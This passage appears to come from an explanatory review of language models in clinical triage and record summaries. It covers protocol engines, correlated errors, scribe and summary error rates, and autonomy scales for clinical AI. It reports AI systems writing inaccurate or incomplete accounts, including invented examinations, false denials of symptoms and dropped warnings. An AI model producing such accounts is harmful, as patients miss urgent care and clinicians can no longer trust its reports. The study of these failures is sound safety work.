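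Jagga and colleagues prefer the separate engine because it lets them trace an error to one step. For example, the system missed a pregnant woman whose blood pressure had risen to 167. The model had correctly recorded severe hypertension, but the relevant rule covered only women enrolled as having high-risk pregnancies, so the remedy was for clinicians to widen the rule. Since the system went live in June 2026, clinicians have added 48 rules without asking engineers to re-test the model. Skipping the re-test is fairly safe when a rule adds an emergency, because the worst the rule can do is cause false alarms. Narrowing a rule is riskier because it can make the system miss emergencies it used to catch. One of the paper's other examples, bleeding a month after a caesarean, calls for a narrower rule.

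In live use, the system has triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms and did not report more missed emergencies than before. The false-alarm rate is less than half the 38% in the test. The different mix of live messages could explain the gap, but busy nurses may also leave some false alarms unmarked.

A separate engine seems to matter more when the model is weak. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models on cancer treatment guidelines, which have the same branching form as triage protocols but serve a different task. Given identical facts about each patient, an engine chose the same pathway as the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for a model with the guideline's entry rules in its instructions. Telling the model to reason step by step did not help.

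The same study shows how much the engine depends on the model that supplies its facts. With carefully structured inputs, the rules matched the clinicians' plans in 67.0% of cases. Agreement fell to 24.7% when the same rules received a free-text profile and the model's own estimate of how far the cancer had spread.

### The model chooses a protocol and follows it

A national protocol set has hundreds of pathways, so something has to choose one. In this design the language model does. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built a chatbot called TriageMD around 100 flowcharts from a family guide by the American Medical Association. It works as follows:

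1. The patient gives an age, a sex and a main concern.
2. A search finds the ten flowcharts whose descriptions are closest to the concern, and a language model picks one.
3. The chatbot asks the flowchart's first yes-or-no question in ordinary language.
4. A model classifies the reply: whether it is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the patient sounds unsure.
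5. If the answer is clear, the chatbot moves to the next question. If not, it asks again.
6. The last box of the flowchart gives the advice.

The chatbot followed flowcharts more reliably than it chose them. It handled 99.10% of 37,200 simulated replies acceptably but picked the right flowchart for only 84.66% of 2,000 opening statements. It often chose wrongly when a patient mentioned two related symptoms together, such as chest pain and breathlessness. It used GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, so a current model would probably choose better.

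Small errors in reading replies also add up over a conversation. If 0.9% of replies are misread and the errors are independent, about 9% of ten-question conversations will contain at least one error. The chatbot confidently misread short answers most often, at 1.89%. The rate for vague answers was only 0.31%, because the chatbot usually asked again.

No part of this system can overrule the flowchart, even if it is the wrong one. A flowchart about headaches may have no box that leads to urgent heart care, however well the model reads the patient's replies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot cannot detect a wrong choice or recover from it. They suggest showing patients the three closest flowcharts, since the right one was among them 95.29% of the time. The patient would then have to recognise it, and the experiment by Bean and colleagues suggests that people are poor at picking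 the relevant option from a list. If no flowchart fits, the chatbot sensibly tells the patient to seek medical attention. The man with the jaw ache is in more danger if a flowchart closely matches what he says about his tablets, because the chatbot would then follow it instead.

The final message could also understate the urgency. TriageMD uses a model to rephrase the flowchart's advice concisely and empathetically, a step that Liu and colleagues did not test. The model could turn "Go to the emergency department now" into a gentle suggestion. A service can prevent this by showing the protocol's own wording for urgent dispositions.

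*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for notes a nurse writes during a call. GPT-5.2 selects one of 314 telephone triage guidelines for adults and answers every question in it from the note. The engine then goes through the answers from the most urgent level down and stops at the first "yes". Some questions link to a more suitable guideline, so a "yes" to one of these can correct a poor initial choice.

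On 566 invented cases, the system gave the right disposition 95% of the time. The same model without guidelines was right 47% of the time, and most of its errors were over-triage. As at Noora, most of the improvement came from the written rules. When the model read the selected guideline and chose a disposition directly, it was right 90% of the time, so working through the questions one by one added five percentage points.

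The test favoured the system, as Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge. The publisher of the guidelines wrote the cases, and each case tested one question in one guideline. On two older sets of vignettes from other researchers, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those vignettes lacked details needed to answer the guidelines' questions, and this system cannot request missing information.

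### The model decides and rules check the result

Here the model proposes a disposition and a set of rules can override it. In the safest version, the rules can raise the urgency but never lower it. If the model suggests a dentist and a rule links jaw pain on effort to same-day care, the man gets same-day care. If no rule applies, the model's suggestion stands, whether it is an ambulance or a dentist, so the rules protect patients only from dangers that someone has listed.

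*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) proposes a ratchet for health centres in Rwanda. The database enforces it, so a fault elsewhere in the software cannot lower the urgency that the rules have set. The system does not treat a message it can't classify as low priority. The design is untested. The list of terms that would trigger the rules is still empty, and no patient has used the system.

Bayizere's experience with the classifier shows why someone might want fixed rules behind it. One trained version changed its predicted urgency for 31.5% of messages when only the capitalisation changed, and for 21.0% after a single typing error. Rules that search for exact words also have trouble with typing errors, so they need to allow for near matches, as the phrase index did in the system Wilson and colleagues evaluated.

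What the rules can catch also depends on which text they examine. In *Medi-Gemma* (2026), a design for clinicians, a component called the SafetyVerifier checks the model's response against fixed safety rules before the clinician sees it. Such a check can catch a dangerous recommendation because it appears in the response, but it is much less likely to catch an omission. If the response discusses only blood-pressure tablets, a rule about jaw pain has nothing to match unless it also searches the man's original message.

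### Both decide and the more urgent answer stands

In the fourth design, the engine and the model each produce a disposition, and the service acts on the more urgent one. If the engine recommends a dentist and the model recommends same-day care, the man is seen that day. If the engine recommends that a clinician call him within an hour and the model classifies the pain as dental, a clinician still calls him within the hour. Unlike the ratchet, this design runs the whole protocol on every case instead of checking for a short list of dangers.

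No one seems to have published a test of a system that follows this rule exactly. The most similar system is *CLARITY* (2025), which directs patients to the right care. To detect emergencies, it uses a statistical classifier that computes a score from the words of the conversation, flags for critical words and a language model's judgement of whether the condition is critical. The classifier raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. This may cause fewer false alarms than acting on every warning, but it lets other evidence outweigh a critical word or the model's judgement, which cannot happen when the more urgent answer stands.

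To apply the rule, a service needs the model and the engine to use the same scale. A model's advice to "see someone today, and go to hospital if it spreads" contains two levels of urgency, and the service has to specify which one the software compares. The engine may also give no answer. In 9 of their 566 cases, Janiszewski and colleagues' system reached the end of the guideline without a single "yes" and recommended nothing. If the software ranks "no answer" below "self-care", it will default to the model's rating in the cases that the protocol failed to cover.

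### Four values for every field

All four designs depend on a record that passes between the conversation and the rules. The simplest record gives each symptom a "yes" or a "no". This is unsafe, because "no" can mean that the patient denied the symptom or that nobody asked. Each field needs four possible values:

- **Present:** the patient reported it.
- **Absent:** the patient denied it.
- **Not asked:** the conversation has not covered it.
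- **Unclear:** the patient's answer does not settle the question.

Suppose the man writes, "I need more of my tablets. My jaw's been aching when I climb the stairs." The model correctly records both the ache and the stairs. The simplified decision table from the discussion of fixed protocols also includes questions about several things he has not mentioned.

| Field | Yes-or-no record | Four-value record |
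|---|---|---|
| Jaw ache | Yes | Present |
| Comes on with effort | Yes | Present |
| Eases with rest | No | Not asked |
| Began recently | No | Not asked |
| Chest pain | No | Not asked |
| Struggling to breathe | No | Not asked |

With the yes-or-no record, the engine suggests a routine appointment or a dentist. The row for a new jaw ache doesn't apply because the ache is recorded as not new. The row for angina requires discomfort that comes on with effort and eases with rest, and the record has a "no" for rest. The man never said that the ache continues when he stops, but the software recorded the missing information as a "no", which made his case look less urgent.

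The four-value record avoids this with a slightly different logic. A rule of the form "A and B" is true if both are present and false if either is absent. A rule of the form "A or B" is true if either is present and false if both are absent. In all other cases, the rule is unresolved. The angina row is therefore unresolved, as are all the more urgent rows. The engine can't yet choose a disposition, but it can list the questions to ask, starting with the most dangerous possibilities.

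The man answers that his breathing is fine and that he has no chest pain, so those fields become "absent". He says the ache goes away after a minute's rest, which makes the angina row true and points to same-day care. Asked when it started, he writes, "a while back, on and off". This doesn't establish whether the ache is new, which would mean a call from a clinician within an hour. The engine should not choose the less urgent row while a more urgent one is unresolved. The app can ask once more, perhaps offering dates. If the answer is still unclear, it is safer to arrange the call or pass the case to a human.

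"Not asked" and "unclear" need separate values because they call for different responses. If the answer is missing, the question still has to be asked, but a patient who has already tried to answer may need a differently worded question or a person to talk to. Treating both values as "present" would send every patient an ambulance for possible breathing trouble, because every record is empty before the first question.

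Most of the systems described above do not yet keep all four values. Janiszewski and colleagues' system treats anything the note doesn't mention as false. This is reasonable for a full note by a trained nurse, who would normally write down a danger sign, but much less so for two sentences from a patient. This assumption probably helps explain the system's poor results on the less detailed vignettes. A version in development would be able to mark an answer as unknown, and then ask the caller or defer to a nurse. TriageMD's classification of replies comes closest to the four values, because it separates an unanswered question from an uncertain answer. Noora's system does not ask for missing context, although Noora's nurses do.

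A service also has to decide what to do when it can't obtain a value. *LLM-Mediated Smart Tele-Primary Care for Rural Older Adults* (Pinto-Mangones, Rivera-Julio and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for homes in rural Colombia, some of which have no device to measure blood oxygen. If the reading is missing and the patient is vulnerable because of age, another illness or a carer's concern, the engine raises the risk by one level. In 60 invented cases, this moved four up a level and none down. The researchers used the same rules to produce the correct answers from complete data, so the test measured only the effect of the missing readings. It did not involve a language model.

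The record should also contain the patient's own words beside each value. A reviewer who sees "breathing difficulty: present" next to a question about an unborn baby's lungs can spot the error in seconds. "Absent" in particular should be supported by a reply from the patient, because a model can infer a denial the patient never made.

### The arithmetic of taking the more urgent answer

Suppose a service receives 1,000 calls, of which 20 are emergencies. In this example, the protocol engine flags 90% of the emergencies (a sensitivity of 0.90) and correctly leaves 80% of the other calls unflagged (a specificity of 0.80). The language model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85.

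The engine alone misses 2 of the 20 emergencies (10%) and raises false alarms for 196 of the 980 other calls (20%). The model alone misses 3 emergencies and raises 147 false alarms.

If the more urgent answer stands, the service misses an emergency only when both parts miss it. If their errors are independent, that probability is 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, so the expected number of misses is 20 × 0.015 = 0.3. The probability that neither part flags a call that isn't an emergency is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. The other 32% of these calls, about 314, become false alarms.

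| | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | 2 | 196 |
| Model alone | 3 | 147 |
| More urgent answer, independent errors | 0.3 | About 314 |

Compared with the engine alone, the combination catches 1.7 more emergencies and raises about 118 more false alarms, or roughly 69 for each extra emergency. This may be worthwhile if each false alarm leads only to a short call from a nurse, but probably not if each one sends an ambulance.

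If one part flags every call, the combined system will also have perfect sensitivity, but it will be useless. Bayizere encountered this kind of failure when the only test for accepting a classifier was how many critical cases it caught. One version passed although it labelled almost every urgent case as critical. A service that combines two systems should therefore set limits on both false alarms and misses.

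### Why the errors are not independent

The figure of 0.3 misses depends on the assumption that the two tests are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2025) notes that researchers commonly assume this because it simplifies the mathematics, although real test results may be correlated. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if two tests tend to agree more than chance would predict, the second is less sensitive among the cases that the first has missed. The service needs the second test to find emergencies only in those cases.

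In the example, the engine misses 2 emergencies, so the expected number missed by both the engine and the model is 2 multiplied by the probability that the model misses an emergency the engine has missed. If their errors are independent, this probability is 15%, the same as for any other emergency, and the expected number is 0.3. If the model misses half of the emergencies that the engine misses, the number is 1. If it misses all of them, the number is 2, and the model adds false alarms without catching any more emergencies.

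When the model supplies the engine's inputs, this probability is likely to be well above 15%. Suppose that in one of the 20 emergencies the model leaves the decisive fact out of the record, and both parts then miss the case. That accounts for one of the engine's two misses and one of the model's three, leaving one and two respectively among the other 19 emergencies. If those remaining errors are independent, the expected number that both miss is 1 × 2 ÷ 19, or about 0.1. The expected total is then about 1.1 emergencies missed by both, nearly four times the earlier figure, though each part is as accurate as before. If false alarms remain independent, there are still about 314.

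The model and the protocol engine could easily both miss the man's jaw ache. If the model records only a request for tablets and then rates the urgency from that record, neither can detect the ache. Having the model rate the original message instead should help, but a model that left the ache out of the record as too minor may well disregard it in the rating for the same reason.

A second language model from another company is at best a partial solution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. In Srirag and colleagues' test, the six models agreed with one another more than with the correct triage levels.

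A better way to make the errors less alike is to give the engine information that has not passed through the model. The app could show everyone who asks for blood-pressure tablets a short fixed form about chest, jaw or arm discomfort on effort, and send the answers straight to the engine. It could also bypass the model's record by searching the patient's original words for worrying phrases. The form may also reveal an ache that the man would never have mentioned in his message. He may still tap the wrong button, but that error has little to do with how the model reads his message.

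Separate tests of the engine and the model cannot show how well the combination works. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* points out that the joint error is hard to estimate when studies have examined each test in isolation. Testers need to run both parts on the same calls and count the emergencies that both miss. At the rate in the example, 10,000 calls would include 200 emergencies. Both parts would miss about 3 of these if their errors were independent and about 11 if they had the shared omissions, so a study of that size could probably distinguish the two cases. Testers would have to follow up the patients whom both parts rated as non-urgent, because neither part would have flagged the emergencies among them.

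## Summarising the history for the person who decides

The person who authorises an action may never read the conversation that led to it. In many systems a language model condenses the conversation, sometimes together with older notes, into a few lines, and the doctor reads those instead. The doctor can correct a mistake in the summary but has no reason to look for something it leaves out.

Once the man with the jaw ache has answered the app's follow-up questions, a model could write either of these summaries:

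> **Summary A:** Man, 61, high blood pressure. Requests more blood-pressure tablets. Also has jaw ache on climbing stairs, gone after a minute's rest, started "a while back, on and off". Denies chest pain and breathlessness.

> **Summary B:** Man, 61, high blood pressure. Requests more blood-pressure tablets. Denies chest pain and breathlessness.

A doctor who reads summary A will probably suspect angina, see the man that day and try to find out when the ache began, while one who reads summary B will probably renew the prescription. Both decisions are reasonable given what each doctor has read. Every statement in summary B is true, and the two denials even suggest that someone has already considered his heart.

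Summary B could also lead the doctor to overrule a correct recommendation from the protocol engine. If the engine recommends same-day care because of the ache, but the summary gives no reason for the urgency, the doctor may think the recommendation is a false alarm and downgrade it.

Doctors often rely on a summary even when they can open the full record. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. When the physicians had both a summary and the record, they used only the summary for 69.5% of the questions. They were right about as often as with the record alone (88.0% against 86.4%). But the summaries followed a template of important facts about heart failure, and the questions were on the same subject, so the study did little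 to test what happens when a summary omits something unexpected.

### How errors get into a summary

Some errors happen before the model writes the summary. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) distinguishes a concern the software never asked about from one the patient stated but the summary omitted. Better questions would fix only the first problem. Patients do sometimes have a different concern from the one on file. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE with patients at a Boston clinic. Of the 114 who started a chat, two wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart.

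If the patient speaks instead of typing, the software may transcribe their words incorrectly. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a system that transcribed nebivolol, a heart drug, as the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". That error is easy to notice, but some others are less obvious.

Older records add the problem of choosing what to include. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, tested a tool that could process only 8,192 tokens, the small pieces of text that models work with. One physician complained that its summary covered just two notes. Current models can process far more, but a model can still omit information from a note it has processed. One of the tool's summaries left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although the tool had summarised a note containing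 this information.

The largest collection of writing errors comes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. The first five examples in the table come from that study, and the last is hypothetical, from Sorin and Klang. The right-hand column gives an invented equivalent for the man with the jaw ache.

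| Error | Example | Equivalent for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The patient answered a question about allergies, but the note gave no allergy status beside a prescription | No mention of the ache |
| Invention | The note of a telephone consultation described a physical examination | "Blood pressure normal today" |
| False or lost negation | The patient had swollen, red knees, but the note recorded both signs as denied | "Denies jaw pain" |
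| Wrong dose | "Up to two 500 mg tablets" of paracetamol became one | Half his usual dose |
| Wrong date or status | The note recorded a heart tracing as done when staff had yet to arrange it | "Heart tracing done" |
| Recast symptom | "I think this is anxiety" became "Symptoms caused by anxiety" | "Dental pain" |

A false denial can be more dangerous than an omission because it discourages the next person from asking, and it is easy to overlook. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared ten interviews by a language model with six by clinicians. Both the model and the clinicians recorded answers on topics that had never come up, but the model did so 2.5 times as often per session. All these answers were negative, and about 95% of the model's were correct. Most people don't have most symptoms, so a guess of "no" is usually right, but it is wrong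 for every patient who has the symptom.

Rewording a symptom can remove evidence against a diagnosis. If a man says his teeth hurt when he climbs stairs and the summary says only "dental pain", the summary supports a dental diagnosis better than his own words did, because it leaves out the stairs.

Scribes also handle requests like his less well. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, general practitioners found that summaries sometimes left out risk factors and tended to be worse when a patient had several complaints.

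### How often summaries are wrong

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, made one of the most detailed counts of errors in AI-written notes. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from the transcripts of 25 primary care consultations with actors, using 18 different set-ups. Fifty doctors then checked the notes for inventions, which researchers usually call hallucinations, and for omissions of clinically relevant information. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

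| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of inventions) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The last two rows divide the totals by 450 because the two percentages can't be compared directly. They have different denominators, and a transcript has nearly four times as many sentences as a note. The notes contained over three times as many major omissions as major inventions because there were so many more omissions overall, although Asgari and colleagues stress that a single invention is more likely than a single omission to be major.

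The model's instructions made a large difference to the number of errors. Under one set-up, 25 notes contained 24 major omissions. A revised prompt, which among other things told the model to include important negative findings and to write "unknown" for missing information, cut this to 10. When the model broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from those, major omissions rose to 47 and major fabrications rose from 4 to 25. This was one experiment with a model from 2023, but it is a reason to write the summary from the conversation and not from the structured record.

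The best set-up produced no major omissions and two major inventions in 25 notes. Asgari and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by humans. However, they refined the prompts on the same 25 consultations they used to measure the errors, so the best results may not hold for new patients.

Fox and colleagues tested scribes that were in commercial use in 2026. The scribes made at least one verified error in 31.3% of notes, or 24.8% excluding the invented names and dates that access to a patient record might have prevented. They omitted information in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which physicians judged 356 notes of their own consultations.

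These rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues used AI models to confirm or reject possible errors. Two clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw. When the researchers gave one model a more lenient instruction, the share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. The severity figures also need care because, although 476 of the 617 graded errors were critical, the process had already discarded many minor ones.

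An error rate can also look reassuring because it is calculated per item rather than per history. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe got 46 of 2,160 items in medication histories wrong, or about 2%. The errors included wrong tablet strengths and a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergy. At that rate, if errors were independent, nearly half of histories with 30 such items would contain at least one error.

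Summaries of existing health records pose their own problems because they may draw on dozens of notes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of single emergency visits. Kahl and colleagues collected ten physicians' comments on summaries of earlier notes. A Stanford hospital put into daily use a tool that summarised patients' stays, and TechTarget reports what the hospital's physicians thought of 100 summaries. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used software to list sentences a summary might have missed, and asked two clinicians which were real omissions.

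| What the model summarised | Model | Summaries | Omissions | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | GPT-4 | 100 | In 47% | In 42% |
| Earlier clinic and hospital notes | GPT-4 | 147 | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| Hospital stays at Stanford | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | In 25% | Inaccuracies in 20%, inventions in 2% |
| Hospital stays, with possible omissions listed for reviewers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 5.6 per summary | Not counted |

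The last two rows concern the same model and a similar task. Physicians at Stanford noticed omissions in a quarter of the summaries, whereas reviewers given a list of possible omissions confirmed several per summary on average. The prompts and patients differed, and Lin and colleagues counted an omission even if only one of the two clinicians confirmed it. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that physicians overlook many omissions when nobody points them out. The Stanford physicians also judged 88% of the summaries to have no potential for harm, but they could hardly have considered omissions they had not noticed.

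Clinicians also leave things out. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions, and physicians writing the same notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time. But a doctor who leaves a jaw ache out of a note has usually heard about it, whereas when software conducts the interview, there may be no clinician who has.

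When software interviews patients, the most useful figure for judging the summaries would be the share of patients whose main concern is missing or wrong. Sorin and Klang propose this measure, but the trials they review don't report it. The nearest evidence comes from *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), in which clinicians read conversations and summaries from a Google chatbot that helps patients prepare for appointments. They thought the summary and suggested topics suited the patient's situation in 98.9% of sessions, but only 67.2% of sessions got good marks for comprehensiveness at every step. The comprehensiveness marks covered the whole conversation, so they are not an error rate for the summary.

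### Why omissions are harder to spot

A reviewer can check for inventions by searching the transcript for support for each sentence of the note. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the notes averaged about 29 sentences and the transcripts about 110. To check for omissions, the reviewer has to go through the whole transcript, decide which sentences matter and see whether the note includes them. Someone who has only the note may still notice an implausible invention, but nothing in summary B would suggest that anything about the jaw was left out.

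Automated checkers have the same difficulty. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by one error and asked language models to rate each note against the transcript. A score of 50% meant the model was no better than chance at rating the flawed note lower. Eight versions of the checker scored 79% to 94% when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

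Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions, so a clean result from such a checker is weak evidence that a summary is complete.

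In some settings, people may catch omissions as well as they catch other errors. In a small experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI replies to patients' messages caught roughly a quarter to a third of each kind. But they could read the patient's message, which a doctor who receives only a summary cannot do.

### Links to the source and the original text

Linking each statement to its source makes it easier to check for inventions, wrong doses and lost negations. The physicians in Verma and colleagues' study valued the references in their summaries, but some wanted to hover over the text to see a source instead of scrolling to the bottom of the page. The study did not test whether the references helped anyone catch an error. Links can't reveal an omission, though, since every statement in summary B could link to the man's own words.

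A service can also work in the opposite direction and check which parts of the source are missing from the summary. OmitEHR, the software that Lin and colleagues built, does this in four steps:

1. A model learns from 5,000 past hospital admissions which sentences in the notes clinicians reflected in their own summaries.
2. For a new patient, it ranks the sentences in the notes and keeps the top 100.
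3. A language model checks whether the new summary covers each of these.
4. The software lists the sentences that are not covered, in their original wording.

The original wording matters because a model that rewrites the notes as separate facts may lose or change details. Reviewers saw the ten highest-ranked sentences for each summary and confirmed an average of 5.6 as omissions, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged which sentences were important. The check took under 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents per summary.

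This is the most promising evidence for any of the remedies, but it comes from only 25 hospital stays. The method also learns from what clinicians included in the past, so it may repeat their habits. If they seldom included passing remarks from requests for tablets, the software would probably rank the man's remark low.

It is simpler to show the doctor a two-sentence message than to summarise it, but many doctors won't have time to read the transcript of a long interview. In the Boston study, clinicians received both the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), they reported not having had a chance to review them. Sorin and Klang suggest that clinicians should be able to check an unclear phrase against the patient's answer without reading the whole conversation. This would help with unclear phrases, but not with information the summary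 leaves out.

Longer summaries are also only a partial solution. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, longer notes tended to omit less but contained more false statements, and they would take clinicians longer to review.

### Copying red flags word for word

It is safer to have ordinary software copy red flags into the summary, so that the language model cannot drop or rephrase them. The software could copy the reply stored beside any red-flag field marked "present". It could also copy any sentence of the original message that contains a worrying phrase, even if the model recorded nothing. The copied words would go at the top of the summary, with the model's text below.

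The first line of the man's summary would be "My jaw's been aching when I climb the stairs", whatever the model wrote below it. If that line also named the rule that raised the urgency, the doctor would know why the engine recommended same-day care.

No one seems to have published a test of this arrangement, so the case for it rests on what happens without it. Fox and colleagues found notes that turned urgent warnings into routine advice. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient to make urgent contact after any sudden weight gain, but the note put this advice with the instructions for a routine booking. Asgari and colleagues found that better prompts reduced major omissions, but a prompt does not guarantee the result.

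Copying guarantees the wording, but the software must first select the right sentence. If the man writes that his "teeth feel funny" on the stairs, the search may find nothing and the model may not record a jaw ache. If a very broad search puts three alarming quotations at the start of nearly every summary, doctors will learn to skip them.

### Asking the patient to confirm

Only the patient knows what he meant, and if he gave his history to software, there may be nobody else who knows what he said. Before suggesting possible diagnoses, AMIE summarises what the patient has reported and invites corrections. Sorin and Klang recommend letting patients correct single details, by voice if they prefer, and sending the corrected version to the clinician. A possible emergency must go to staff without waiting for the patient to approve the summary, so that confirmation doesn't delay urgent care.

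Patients are probably better at correcting false statements than at noticing omissions. The man would object to "denies jaw pain", but he might well approve summary B, because he did ask for tablets and doesn't know that his jaw pain could be related to his heart. Even a plain factual error can get past this step. In one of the Boston conversations, a supervising physician had to correct AMIE's statement that a patient's past operation had not happened yet.

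A patient's approval is also a poor guide to clinical quality. In Tan and colleagues' study, patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same sessions did not correlate significantly. This is only indirect evidence, because the patients rated how prepared and satisfied they felt, not the summary's accuracy.

Asking for more than a yes or no may help. Sorin and Klang cite a study in which family doctors asked patients whether there was "something else" they wanted to discuss. Fewer concerns went unaddressed than before, and visits did not get longer. An app could ask the same question under the summary, but the man would still have to think the ache was worth mentioning again.

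### Findings before the suggested diagnosis

The order of a summary may influence how a doctor interprets it. If the first line is "Probable dental problem", a jaw ache in the third line looks like confirmation, and the doctor may accept the software's suggestion out of automation bias. If the summary starts with the patient's jaw ache when climbing stairs, the doctor can form an opinion before seeing the software's.

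There is little evidence for this remedy. Clinicians in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* worried that AI summaries might anchor their reasoning, but the study did not measure whether this happened. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, recommends separating documented facts from the software's interpretation. This takes almost no effort, so a service need not wait for a trial to do it.

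The results from Boston are another reason not to lead with a single diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 90% of patients, but its first suggestion was right for only 56%. A summary that opened with that suggestion would have shown the doctor a wrong diagnosis first for the other 44%.

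## Which actions need a human's authorisation

A clinician can't read a summary before every action, so a service has to decide which actions need approval and which the software may take by itself. The app used by the man with the jaw ache might give him information about his tablets, suggest a same-day appointment, renew his prescription and close his request. The service can't use one rule for all of these, because a doctor's approval matters much more for some than for others.

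*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* points out that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should change as systems become more autonomous. Several groups have proposed scales of autonomy, which at least let people state what a given system may do.

### A scale from information to management

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels, A0 to A4. They assign levels to individual actions within a task and workflow, not to whole products, so one app can have actions at several levels. The examples below are hypothetical.

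| Level | What the software does | Example for the man |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supplies information | Shows his doctor his recent blood-pressure readings |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends something that a person must then carry out | Suggests to his doctor that the ache could be angina |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action and releases it once a person approves | Fills in the prescription for his doctor to sign |
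| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts by itself within set limits | Renews the prescription if the dose is unchanged and his last reading was normal |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts what it does | Follows his readings at home and changes his drugs in response |

The level depends mainly on who can carry out the action and whether a human has to authorise each case. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the software influences the decision, how far its actions extend over time and whether its scope can change, but only to describe the system further.

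Unlike at A1, software at A2 prepares actions that can take effect as soon as someone releases them. At A2, Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation of each case before the software releases the action. A doctor makes the decision at both levels, but at A1 the doctor has to open the record, choose the drug and enter the dose, and may notice a problem while doing so. At A2 a mistake can reach the patient after one click. Authorisation also isn't informed if the doctor's summary left out the jaw ache.

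At A3, unlike at A2, the software may act without anyone approving the individual case at the time. Having clinicians approve the rules beforehand, or having someone review the case afterwards, does not make the action A2. Smart Triage's automatic bookings would therefore count as A3, and so would a renewal issued at eleven at night that a pharmacist reads the next afternoon.

Other scales have a similar dividing line. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* runs from L0 to L5 and puts the change from advice to delegated execution at L3. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which isn't specific to medicine, names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver roughly corresponds to A2 and an observer to A3 or A4. The same paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability,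 since developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action.

People disagree about whether health services should move up these scales. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) divides prescribing software into four levels and places most commercial products in the lower two, assistive and semi-autonomous. PHTI argues that realising the full value of AI requires progress towards the upper two, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. Liu and Liu consider greater autonomy optional and think A1 or A2 may remain appropriate.

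The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies in June 2026 stating that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. Its position in October was less absolute. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the new framework addresses which tasks AI agents should be allowed to perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for them. The framework also requires evidence and sustained performance before agents take on clinical functions.

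A scale based on who carries out the action is hard to apply to advice given directly to patients. A message telling the man to rest his jaw and see a dentist looks like A0 or A1, but it can have the same effect as refusing him an appointment. A service that uses the scale should therefore count "no further care" as an action.

### The automation scope of practice

A level of autonomy describes what software may do, but not whether it should have that permission. For this, Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, propose an "automation scope of practice", similar to the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. A hospital would apply it in four steps:

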